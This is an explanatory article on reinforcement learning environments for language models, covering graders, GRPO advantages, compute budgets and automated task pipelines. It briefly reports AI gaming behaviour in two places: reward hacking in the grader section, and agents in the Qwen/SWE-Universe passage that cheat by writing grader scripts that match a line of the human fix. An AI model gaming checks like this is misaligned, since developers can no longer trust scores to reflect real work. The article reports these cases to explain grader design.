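# Reinforcement learning environments as the successor to curated pretraining text

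## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and how does a model learn from one?

A reinforcement learning environment is a setting, usually a piece of software, in which an AI model takes actions, sees the results and receives a score for what it achieved. Developers of large language models use environments to train them by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The task might be fixing a bug in a software project, finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website or building a table in a spreadsheet.

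### Predicting text and attempting tasks

A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text that people have already written. Developers curate this pretraining corpus by choosing, filtering, deduplicating and mixing the text. The model then learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each position, the one right answer is the token that actually comes next, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to it. The corpus is fixed before training starts, so nothing the model generates during training changes the text it is trained on next.

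A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may reply "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. This example comes from *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models with reinforcement learning on a small budget. Developers usually address the problem with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the tokens of good responses, called demonstrations. Verma found a limit to this kind of imitation with a model that was supposed to use a search engine. In the demonstrations, experts searched, found too little and searched again with a better query. The fine-tuned model wrote tidy queries, but it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway, because it had not learned when a second search is worthwhile.

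In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own output, whereas next-token prediction typically uses a static, external dataset (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026). Someone has to supply a way to check solutions, but the solutions don't have to be written in advance, so the model can find a method that appears in no demonstration.

A drawback of reinforcement learning is that its training signal is much sparser than that of next-token prediction, where the model learns from every token. An attempt at a task may produce only a single number after thousands of tokens. The model also has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason developers normally leave reinforcement learning until after a great deal of pretraining. It is less clear how much pretraining the model needs. In the experiments in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement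 learning improved checkpoints trained on only 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

### The parts of an environment

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a guide to testing agents, which are models that use tools to work through a job over many steps. In one of its tasks, an agent has to fix a program's login code, which lets a user in when the password field is empty. One of the project's tests, which currently fails, submits an empty password and checks that the program refuses it.

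The **environment** is the setting in which the model acts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, define it as the set of actions open to the model together with the surrounding context that determines what those actions do. Here the context is an operating system and the project's files, frozen at one saved version, and the actions are reading files, editing them and running commands. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give a formal version, a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of:

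- a set of states (everything on the machine);
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, giving the probability of each next state after an action;
- a set of observations, with a function that determines which of them the model receives;
- a reward function;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Partially observable" means that the model never observes the whole state. It observes only the text its commands print, so it can't use the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

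In software, this is a short loop. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a common interface for it. Calling `reset()` starts an episode. Calling `step()` submits an action and returns an observation, a numerical reward and a flag that shows whether the episode is over. A word game and an office calendar can use the same loop even though their actions and scoring differ.

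A **task** is one goal within an environment, made up of an instruction ("fix the login fault") and a grader. The **grader**, which many papers call a verifier, scores the attempt. It can be a program, a test suite or another model working from a list of criteria. For the login fault, the grader needs to run both the project's failing test and the tests that already pass, because a model graded only on the failing test could pass by making the login refuse everybody. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real faults in Python projects, therefore accepts a repair only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI reports using a similar rule to select environments. It kept a repository only if the known human repair made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail.

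Real tasks of this type are fairly large. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 of them from 11 Python projects. On average, a task had about 760 tests, ten of which had to change from failing to passing, and the human fix changed about 70 lines.

What a grader checks matters as much as how strict it is. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders still make mistakes, and a model can earn a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking.

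A language model only produces text, so it needs a **scaffold**, or harness, to turn that text into commands and return the results. This software gives the model its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts. In one scaffold that Pan and colleagues used, the model had a command line and a file editor. Any score reflects the performance of the model and the scaffold together, although the choice of scaffold does not always make much difference. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved between 72% and 74% of SWE-bench Verified under several scaffolds.

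A **rollout**, also called a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final state. The successful rollouts that Pan and colleagues collected each took about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Because models choose their tokens partly at random, two rollouts of the same task can end differently. The **pass rate** is the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. It depends on both the task and the model, so it changes as the model learns.

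### Where the words vary

None of this vocabulary is standard, and "environment" and "task" cause the most confusion. In Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers (isolated software systems that a computer can copy and discard), a task contains the environment. A Harbor task is a folder with an instruction file, a recipe for building the container, a test script and a solution, according to the documentation of Thinking Machines, an AI company whose training service accepts the format. On Prime Intellect, which hosts environments made by its users, an environment instead contains a whole dataset of tasks, plus the harness and the scoring rules. Its newer *Environment Hub* page uses "taskset" for a collection of tasks and the code that loads it. Barber and Denain point out that in traditional reinforcement learning, the scoring is part of the environment and a task is a particular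 starting state.

A claim about "thousands of environments" is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the count is of settings or of the goals set within them. A coding environment often has only one task because setting up another repository is easy, while one replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 1,827 synthetic environments with 4,417 tasks.

### One training step

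The most common recipe is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI used to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step of that training run sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in total. A simple program graded the attempts by comparing final answers with known ones for math problems and running test cases for programming problems.

A raw score is hard to learn from. A pass on a task that the model nearly always solves is no news, and a pass on one it nearly always fails is worth a lot. The algorithm needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the model would ordinarily do. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict this, usually one about as large as the model itself. GRPO takes the average score of the other attempts at the same task, with the attempt itself included. Since every attempt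 in the group faced the same task, its difficulty cancels out. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the login fault, each in a fresh copy of the repository, and two of them pass. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If four had passed, each of those would have had an advantage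 of +1.

The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt opened three irrelevant files before finding the fault, those commands get the same +1.73 as the repair, and their effect averages out only over many more attempts.

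Moving a token's probability past a set limit brings no further benefit in training, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. Verma puts the usual limit at about 20% in either direction. DeepSeek-AI used a far looser limit for DeepSeek-R1 and warned that a tight one can cut off the learning signal for many tokens. The updated model makes the next round of attempts, and the cycle repeats. Generating the attempts takes most of the time because the model writes them one token at a time.

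### When every attempt gets the same score

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every score minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. The task then contributes nothing to the update, though its eight attempts used as much computing as any others.

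Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result for pass-or-fail grading. With $k$ passes among $G$ attempts, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and GRPO's update on the task is exactly this number times the difference between the average direction that favours the passing attempts and the average direction that favours the failing ones. The multiplier is 0.43 for two passes in eight, peaks at 0.5 for an even split and vanishes at both ends.

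Unanimous groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, are common. A task with pass rate $p$ produces one with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, that is about 10% at a pass rate of 25% and about 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal across a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, so developers select tasks by difficulty.

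Later recipes handle the spread of scores differently. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every attempt got the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. The variant Dr. GRPO and the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* both drop the division by the standard deviation, which shifts weight towards tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. Without that division, the two passing repairs would get +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. All these versions still compare each score with the group's mean.

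Because the attempts are compared with one another, one false score also affects how the others are judged. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a developer on the OpenEnv project was training a model to paint and found that the scoring software returned zero whenever it timed out, as though the picture were bad. The fix was to return no score and leave the attempt out of the group. In the login example, recording a crashed test run as a failure would push the model away from a repair that may have been correct, and would lower the average used to judge the other seven attempts.

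### Three uses of the same environment

The same repository, instruction and test script can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to generate examples for supervised training. Harbor's developers had earlier released Terminal-Bench as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and they write on Harbor's *Motivation* page that they were surprised when people began using it for the other two purposes. Barber and Denain list the same three uses. Reinforcement learning is the main one. An employee of a company that builds environments told them that requests for it outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

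Benchmarking measures how well the model does on the tasks while its weights stay fixed. The tasks must not overlap with the training set, which is why Pan and colleagues took their training tasks from projects that SWE-bench does not use. Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that repairs the login fault 25% of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%. Tasks on which every attempt gets the same result are useless for a GRPO update but still useful in a benchmark. Anthropic recommends suites that an agent should pass nearly every time, because a drop in the score then means that something has broken.

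For supervised training, developers run a model through the tasks and use the rollouts that the grader passes as demonstrations. They discard the failures, which GRPO would have used to push the model away from what did not work. In 2024, Pan and colleagues collected 491 successful rollouts from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Leading models have since passed 80%, but the method remains in use. The demonstrations can also come from an earlier version of the model that learns from them. DeepSeek-AI filtered the output of a reinforcement-trained model in this way and used it for a further round of supervised training while developing DeepSeek-R1.

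Supervised training needs only one good rollout, while GRPO needs several with different scores. Barber and Denain heard that supervised training is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get. One founder also told them that laboratories behind the frontier lean towards it, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up and adding examples to a fine-tuning mix is easy.

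## Why did data work shift from filtering web text to building tasks?

Until about 2024, improving training data mostly meant improving the pretraining corpus. Raw web crawls are full of advertising, spam and near-duplicate pages, which curators try to remove.

Filtering web text could improve models considerably. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face had a language model rate web pages for educational value. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and used it to reduce a corpus of 15 trillion tokens to about 1.3 trillion. They then trained one model on the filtered text and another on the same amount of text from the full corpus. Filtering raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

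Filtering can only select from what people have already written. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that if trends continued, developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The stock of text has not run out yet. DeepSeek-AI pretrained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens, which is 15% of the central estimate of that stock, and the total includes images and repeated documents. Good text is scarcer, since a filter as strict as FineWeb's discards more than 90% of the text it processes. But scarcity is only part of the reason developers turned to building tasks. Reinforcement learning had also begun to produce large gains on problems with checkable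 answers.

### From checkable answers to agents

Developers already commonly used reinforcement learning to train language models before this shift, but the reward usually came from human opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where factual correctness matters, as in mathematics and code. A program can check millions of answers without the fatigue or bias toward confident-sounding answers that can affect human raters.

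OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, trained on the graded mathematics and programming problems described above, followed in January 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the arrival of reasoning models a pivotal moment for fields in which answers can be verified. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says mathematics came first because it is easy to grade. Developers then expanded into areas such as healthcare and financial modelling.

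Training then moved from answering questions to acting. *Kimi K2*, a July 2025 report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its post-training used both a large pipeline that synthesized examples of agent work and reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments.

Developers could draw on the entire internet for pretraining, as Kourabi and Patel put it, but no equivalent collection of tasks exists for training agents, so they have to build most of them from scratch. A web page may explain how to file an expense claim, but it doesn't come with a working expense system, receipts and a program that checks the result. The tasks also differ from one laboratory to the next, whereas everyone could crawl much the same web.

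The turn to reinforcement learning may explain much of the recent progress in AI. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. If so, that is strong evidence that a developer can make a lot of progress without a better base model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers looser support, finding that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but it dates the change to April 2024, five months before o1 came out.

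Some of the gain also came from using more computing power when the models answer questions. The essay *How well does RL scale* examines a case in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score a little directly and also enabled it to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The longer chains accounted for much more of the improvement, but unlike training, they require extra computing power for every question.

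### How much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models needed very little extra training. Later figures are higher, but they don't all measure the same thing. The largest comes from the product page for *Composer*, a coding model from the company behind the Cursor programming tool, since renamed Grok Build.

| Model | Reported or estimated share | What the share covers | Source |
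|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models | About 1% on top of the base model's training cost | Reinforcement learning | *How well does RL scale* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | Probably under 5% of pretraining compute | All post-training | Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, as of January 2026 | About 5% of pretraining compute | All post-training | Kourabi and Patel |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Over 10% of pretraining cost | All post-training | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
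| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% of total compute | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | Cursor |

DeepSeek-AI argues that open models had been falling behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. It presents its 10% as a correction, and it developed a more stable reinforcement learning procedure so that it could spend more.

Cursor's figure means that it used nearly six times as much compute as had gone into Kimi K2.5, the open Moonshot model it started from. That compute covers further next-token prediction as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor was also building a programming specialist from a general model that another company had paid to pretrain. A developer starting from nothing would divide its compute very differently.

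Reinforcement learning's share of cost also differs from its share of computation, because generating attempts keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. At the midpoints, reinforcement learning that uses a tenth as many operations as pretraining would cost about a fifth as much in chip time.

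*K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open account of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that pretraining still took most of the compute. Reinforcement learning for the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, took 4.7 days, with specialists for different domains training in parallel. The supervised fine-tuning that followed took 8.6 days.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning's share of the training budget should keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the trade-off on small models, with 20 million to 680 million parameters. The experimenters stopped pretraining at 8 to 11 points, gave each checkpoint the same supervised fine-tuning and then ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. For the score on a single attempt, the best split gave a larger fraction to reinforcement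 learning as the total budget grew. For pass@16, where one success in 16 attempts is enough, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models and sometimes lowered the score slightly, so more pretraining could be the better use of the budget.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) addresses the same question with a mathematical model of training. In the model, pretraining gets the largest share of an optimal compute budget, and reinforcement learning's share first rises as the budget grows, then falls. Neither result comes from a frontier-scale run, so I would not use them to predict how much compute a large laboratory should devote to each stage. They are still evidence against simply extrapolating reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 10% and beyond.

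### The case that tasks matter more than algorithms

In September 2026, DeepSeek-AI made the strongest statement of the shift. It trained *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* with a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from stronger teachers' predictions on its own output. It put nearly all its effort into synthesizing tasks and constructing environments automatically, and introduced no new post-training algorithm. It reports that improvements in the scale, diversity and verifiability of this material explain "essentially all of the observed gains", and concludes that work on data and environments currently yields much larger gains than work on new algorithms.

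The scores fit this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new model's predecessor, solved 54.4% of the software engineering tasks in DeepSWE, and the new model solved 74.2%. On the harder command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, the score rose from 7.6% to 30.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions that doesn't require acting in an environment, it rose only from 89.9% to 90.9%.

But these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the tasks. The new model also had a different architecture, almost twice as many parameters in its main network and a larger corpus. DeepSeek-AI scaled up reinforcement learning too, and its training curves show scores rising with the number of steps. Longer training may explain some of the improvement, although it requires a supply of suitable tasks. Because DeepSeek-AI didn't change the algorithm, its results show that a developer can improve a model a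 lot without a new algorithm, but not how much a better one would have added.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. One of these methods addresses the problem that every token in a long attempt gets the same advantage. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. They then train the model, for that turn only, towards the predictions it makes with the hint. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, so its results don't show which change mattered most.

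### Why "successor" is too strong a word

DeepSeek-AI has kept putting effort into its pretraining corpus, which suggests that environments have not replaced corpus curation. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The corpus described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) exceeds 32 trillion tokens, and the one for V4.1-Flash is about three times the size of V3's.

Filtering has also become more elaborate. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the curators removed web pages that software had generated in bulk from templates, to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from too much machine-generated text. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, they also removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models, which they regard as hidden duplication because it mostly rewords existing information. They brought in more subject experts to define quality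 and tested data mixtures on progressively larger models before the main run.

DeepSeek-AI gives this work part of the credit for a better base model, the model before post-training. The V4.1-Flash base model has about a third as many parameters as the larger V4-Pro, yet it scores slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (74.1% against 73.5%), and on the programming test HumanEval (79.4% against 76.8%). It does much worse at recalling facts, scoring 42.3% against 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified. The architecture changed at the same time, so these scores don't isolate the effect of curation. DeepSeek-AI also credits essentially all its post-training gains to tasks and environments, which doesn't conflict with its claim about curation because the two concern different stages of training.

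The stages also depend on each other. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains Cursor's finding that a lower pretraining loss, meaning better next-token prediction, led to better performance after reinforcement learning, so even a developer with excellent environments has a reason to keep improving its corpus. After building Composer 2.5 on someone else's base model, Cursor itself began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. Kourabi and Patel consider reinforcement learning the main route to new capabilities, but they also report significant gains from larger pretraining runs at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google.

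Developers now build tasks in addition to filtering web text. Much of the new effort goes into tasks, particularly for agents, but pretraining text still supplies most of a model's knowledge.

### Rollouts as training text

The two kinds of data also increasingly overlap, because a rollout is itself text. Developers can save the instruction, the model's commands and the computer's replies, and use them for next-token prediction. Much of this happens in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective body of data. Kourabi and Patel describe laboratories adding rollouts from one model's reinforcement learning to the mid-training data of a later model.

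*DeepSeek-V4* used agent data in mid-training to improve coding. *K2-Horizon* included agent rollouts from the start of a mid-training stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens, well before any reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* introduced records of computer use even earlier, in the pretraining corpus.

An environment can produce new text with information that was not on the web, as well as a score. When an agent tries a repair and runs the test suite, the error messages come from the software and record what happened. Rollouts therefore differ from the machine-generated text that DeepSeek-AI removed, because they contain more than a model's own words.

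## How are tasks and environments made in large numbers?

People can write tasks by hand, but the largest collections come from automated pipelines that reuse bug fixes, web pages, finished programs and office documents that people made for other purposes. A pipeline has to produce an environment, an instruction and a grader that fit together. The simplest way to check this is to run the grader on a known correct solution, which should pass, and on the untouched starting state, which should fail. A known solution is easy to find for some types of work, but for others the pipeline has to generate one or work without it.

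### Mining software repositories

A pipeline can turn public bug fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub into tasks. Someone reports a bug in an issue, and someone submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and often to the tests. The pipeline takes the version of the project from just before the fix and uses the issue as the instruction, the tests as the grader and the human fix as the known solution.

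DeepSeek-AI mined millions of these pairs for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It used rules and a language model to remove pairs that lacked a reasonable description of the fault, a matching repair or tests to check it. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 then installed the software each project depends on and got the tests to run. After the test-based check on the human repair, described earlier, 24,667 coding tasks remained, in languages including Python, Java, C++ and Go.

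Most recorded code changes can't be turned into tasks. For *SWE-Next* (2026), researchers ran 102,582 pairs of before-and-after versions from 3,971 projects. The later version improved some test results without making any worse in only 2,308 pairs, about 2%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a similar yield, about 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests, even though its pipeline had separate agents to set up the environment, write tests and describe the problem. Setting up environments also takes a lot of work, since an old version of a program may run only with equally old versions of its libraries. The *SWE-Next* pipeline reduced this work by reusing one environment for changes made at around the same time. It finished in 30 hours and used 639 gigabytes to store the environments.

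*SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a much larger collection of 807,693 environments, built by an agent whose model the developers had trained for the job. That is too many graders for people to read, and building agents sometimes cheat. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, agents took superficial shortcuts when writing scripts to distinguish the faulty version of a program from the repaired one. A script could, for example, search for a particular line of the human repair instead of running the program. It would separate the two versions perfectly but reject any correct repair that used different code. The Qwen team therefore filtered out graders that did not really work and trained a dedicated model to build better environments. A quality-assurance agent then removed ambiguous tasks and tests that did not match their instructions. The *SWE-Universe*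 pipeline checks for such shortcuts while the agent is still building the environment.

A pipeline can also create faults instead of looking for them. The Qwen team started with projects that already had working containers and test suites, then broke the code with changes, some written by a model and others generated by fixed rules. It kept a fault only if existing tests failed and undoing the change made them pass again. A model wrote a matching issue description, and the pipeline withheld the test files that exposed the fault so that the solver could not read them to learn what to fix. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives the total as about 800,000 tasks in at least nine languages.

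Injected faults always come with a known solution, and one well-tested project can supply many of them. But the check can't show that a fault resembles the mistakes programmers make. Many of the tasks also share a project, so the 800,000 tasks represent far fewer distinct environments.

### Building the tools, data and task together

Coding tasks made up less than a third of the roughly 85,000 tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*:

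| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The search tasks use the real web, but models wrote the questions. An agent picked an obscure person, place or thing from web text, researched it with search tools, and wrote a question and its answer. Several differently configured agents then tried to answer the question. A checking agent with its own search tools kept the question only if the reference answer was right and every attempted answer was wrong.

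For general tool use, DeepSeek-AI had an agent create everything. The agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a container with a command line and a search tool. It then works through these steps:

1. It finds or generates relevant data and stores them in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for querying the database, each a small function.
3. It proposes a simple task, together with a solution program and a grader, both in Python.
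4. It runs the grader on the solution's output. If the grader rejects the output, the agent changes one program or the other until they agree.
5. It makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if the existing ones are no longer enough.

The solution program can do calculations and call the tools, but it isn't allowed to read the database directly. This guarantees that a model with the same tools can reach an answer the grader accepts. That answer may still not satisfy the instruction, because the same agent wrote the instruction, the solution and the grader, and could have misread the instruction when writing both programs.

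*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives one of these tasks in full. A traveller wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. Everything planned for a day must be in that day's city. The rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. If it costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. If it costs between 500 and 800 yuan, the attraction can cost up to 180 yuan and only one restaurant needs 4.0 stars. If it costs less than that, one restaurant with 3.2 stars is enough. The model has tools for tasks such as listing a city's hotels, looking up an attraction and checking the weather, and it submits its plan in a fixed format.

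The task is hard to solve because there are so many possible plans. Suppose the database holds ten cities, each with ten hotels, twenty restaurants and ten attractions. A day needs one hotel, two restaurants and one attraction, so each city offers 10 × 20 × 19 × 10 = 38,000 plans for a day. Choosing three different cities in order gives

$$10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 38{,}000^3 \approx 4 \times 10^{16}$$

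possible trips. The grader has to examine only one of them. It looks for repeats among three cities and twelve bookings, confirms where each booking is and compares a few prices and ratings with the budget rule. Programs that generate logic puzzles at a chosen difficulty rely on the same gap between solving and checking.

The task is easier than that number makes it seem, though. A methodical planner can choose the cities first and then fill in one day at a time, because only the second day has a budget. Much of the work is collecting prices and ratings through the tools, applying the right branch of the rule and keeping track of earlier choices.

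The pipeline produced thousands of environments. After running reinforcement learning on them, DeepSeek-AI kept only the tasks the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left the 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. A task the model fails 100 times may be faulty, perhaps because the instruction omits something the grader requires. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from even a sound task if every attempt in the group fails.

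Requiring one success in 100 attempts is lenient. A task with a 1% pass rate has a 63% chance of meeting that requirement, but a group of 16 attempts at it has only a 15% chance of containing a success. The filter also depends on the model, so some discarded tasks may have been sound ones that a stronger model could have learned from.

The tasks are difficult even for the model that wrote them. On a random sample of 50, it solved 12% on the first attempt and 26% within four attempts, while GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt. A model can write tasks that it usually fails because the writer develops the data, solution and difficulty together and can revise any of them, whereas the solver starts with only the instruction and the tools.

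### Using real data and copying real applications

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, takes more of its material from the real world. Its themes come from documentation for existing tools, product requirement documents, and specifications of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. For each theme, a research agent builds a database from structured data it finds on the web, then enlarges it over several rounds. A coding agent writes tools for the database and tests for each tool. This process produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, and scores on outside benchmarks rose as the researchers trained on more of the environments.

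The pipeline creates many of its tasks by generating the solution before the request. It builds a graph of the tools, with strong links where one tool needs another's output. For example, the tool that looks up an order needs the order number from the tool that creates it. The pipeline takes a random walk along the graph, favouring strong links, to get a sequence of tool calls. It runs the sequence, records the result as the answer and has a model write a request that the result would satisfy, without naming the tools in the request. For tasks that need loops or conditions, a model writes the request first, then a program that solves it and another that checks the answer.

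*Agent-World* checks tasks much more strictly than tools. It keeps a tool that compiles and passes more than half of its own tests, but it keeps a task only if an agent succeeds at least twice in five attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 5% would have only about a 2% chance of passing this filter, though it would almost certainly pass DeepSeek-AI's, which requires one success in 100 attempts. A stricter filter removes more broken tasks, but also more hard ones. Yet *Agent-World* reports that a strong commercial model solved most of the finished tasks only once in ten attempts. That result is difficult to reconcile with the filter unless the steps that make tasks harder came after it.

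In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the environments themselves more thoroughly. They inferred themes from existing collections of tasks, and a model wrote each environment as a Python program with invented data. One agent then called the tools for 100 rounds, sometimes improperly, for example by trying to delete a nonexistent file. A second agent read the code, the result and the change in the database, and judged whether the tool had behaved correctly. The researchers discarded environments that scored below 85%, leaving 191 with about 7,000 tasks. The graders inspect only the final state of the environment, so they accept any route to the right outcome. They also give partial credit for meeting some of the conditions.

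*CUA-Gym* (2026) builds mock web applications for training models to use websites. Real sites are unsuitable because they require logins and limit how often a visitor can make requests, and the trainer can't inspect their internal state or reset it after each attempt. To make each copy, one agent studies the real product and its screenshots and writes a specification, and two others build and revise the copy until it matches. The trainer can load a different starting state for each task, so one copy supports many tasks, and many attempts can run at once without affecting each other.

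### Replicating existing software

A finished program can serve as the known solution to a task. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed replication training, in which a model has to reproduce existing software. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds environments. Each task has a detailed specification and a reference implementation, and the model passes if its version behaves the same way. They suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as obscure encryption programs, and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

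The argument for replicating existing software is that it can supply a very large number of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 used about six years' worth of tasks, measured by how long people would need to do them. Barnett and colleagues estimated that spending as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on frontier pretraining would take roughly 10,000 years' worth. Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, just as nobody could write a pretraining corpus by hand, but the internet already has an enormous amount of software. Replication also doesn't require a project to have a useful history of repairs, because the reference program gives the right output for any input a tester tries.

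Grading is objective in principle, because the copy either matches the original or doesn't, but a grader can compare the two on only a finite number of inputs, and a copy can match on all of those and still be wrong on others. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering, and that the tasks are somewhat artificial, since programmers rarely have to duplicate a program exactly except when moving it to a new platform or replacing an old system. They argue that the work trains a model to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own mistakes and keep going, skills that are useful in other jobs too.

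*ProgramGym* (2026) gives the model a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The model works in a container without network access, so it can't download the original source code. It has to learn how the program behaves by running it, then design and code its own version. The paper names two obstacles to producing such tasks in bulk. The hidden tests that compare the two programs' behaviour have to cover more than the obvious cases, and a single pipeline has to compile thousands of programs in different languages.

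### Rebuilding professional work

Office work rarely comes with tests or a reference program. A company chooses a supplier using forecasts, quotations and emails that it doesn't publish, and two competent analysts may write different reports from them. Pipelines for this work have to assemble the documents as well as the task.

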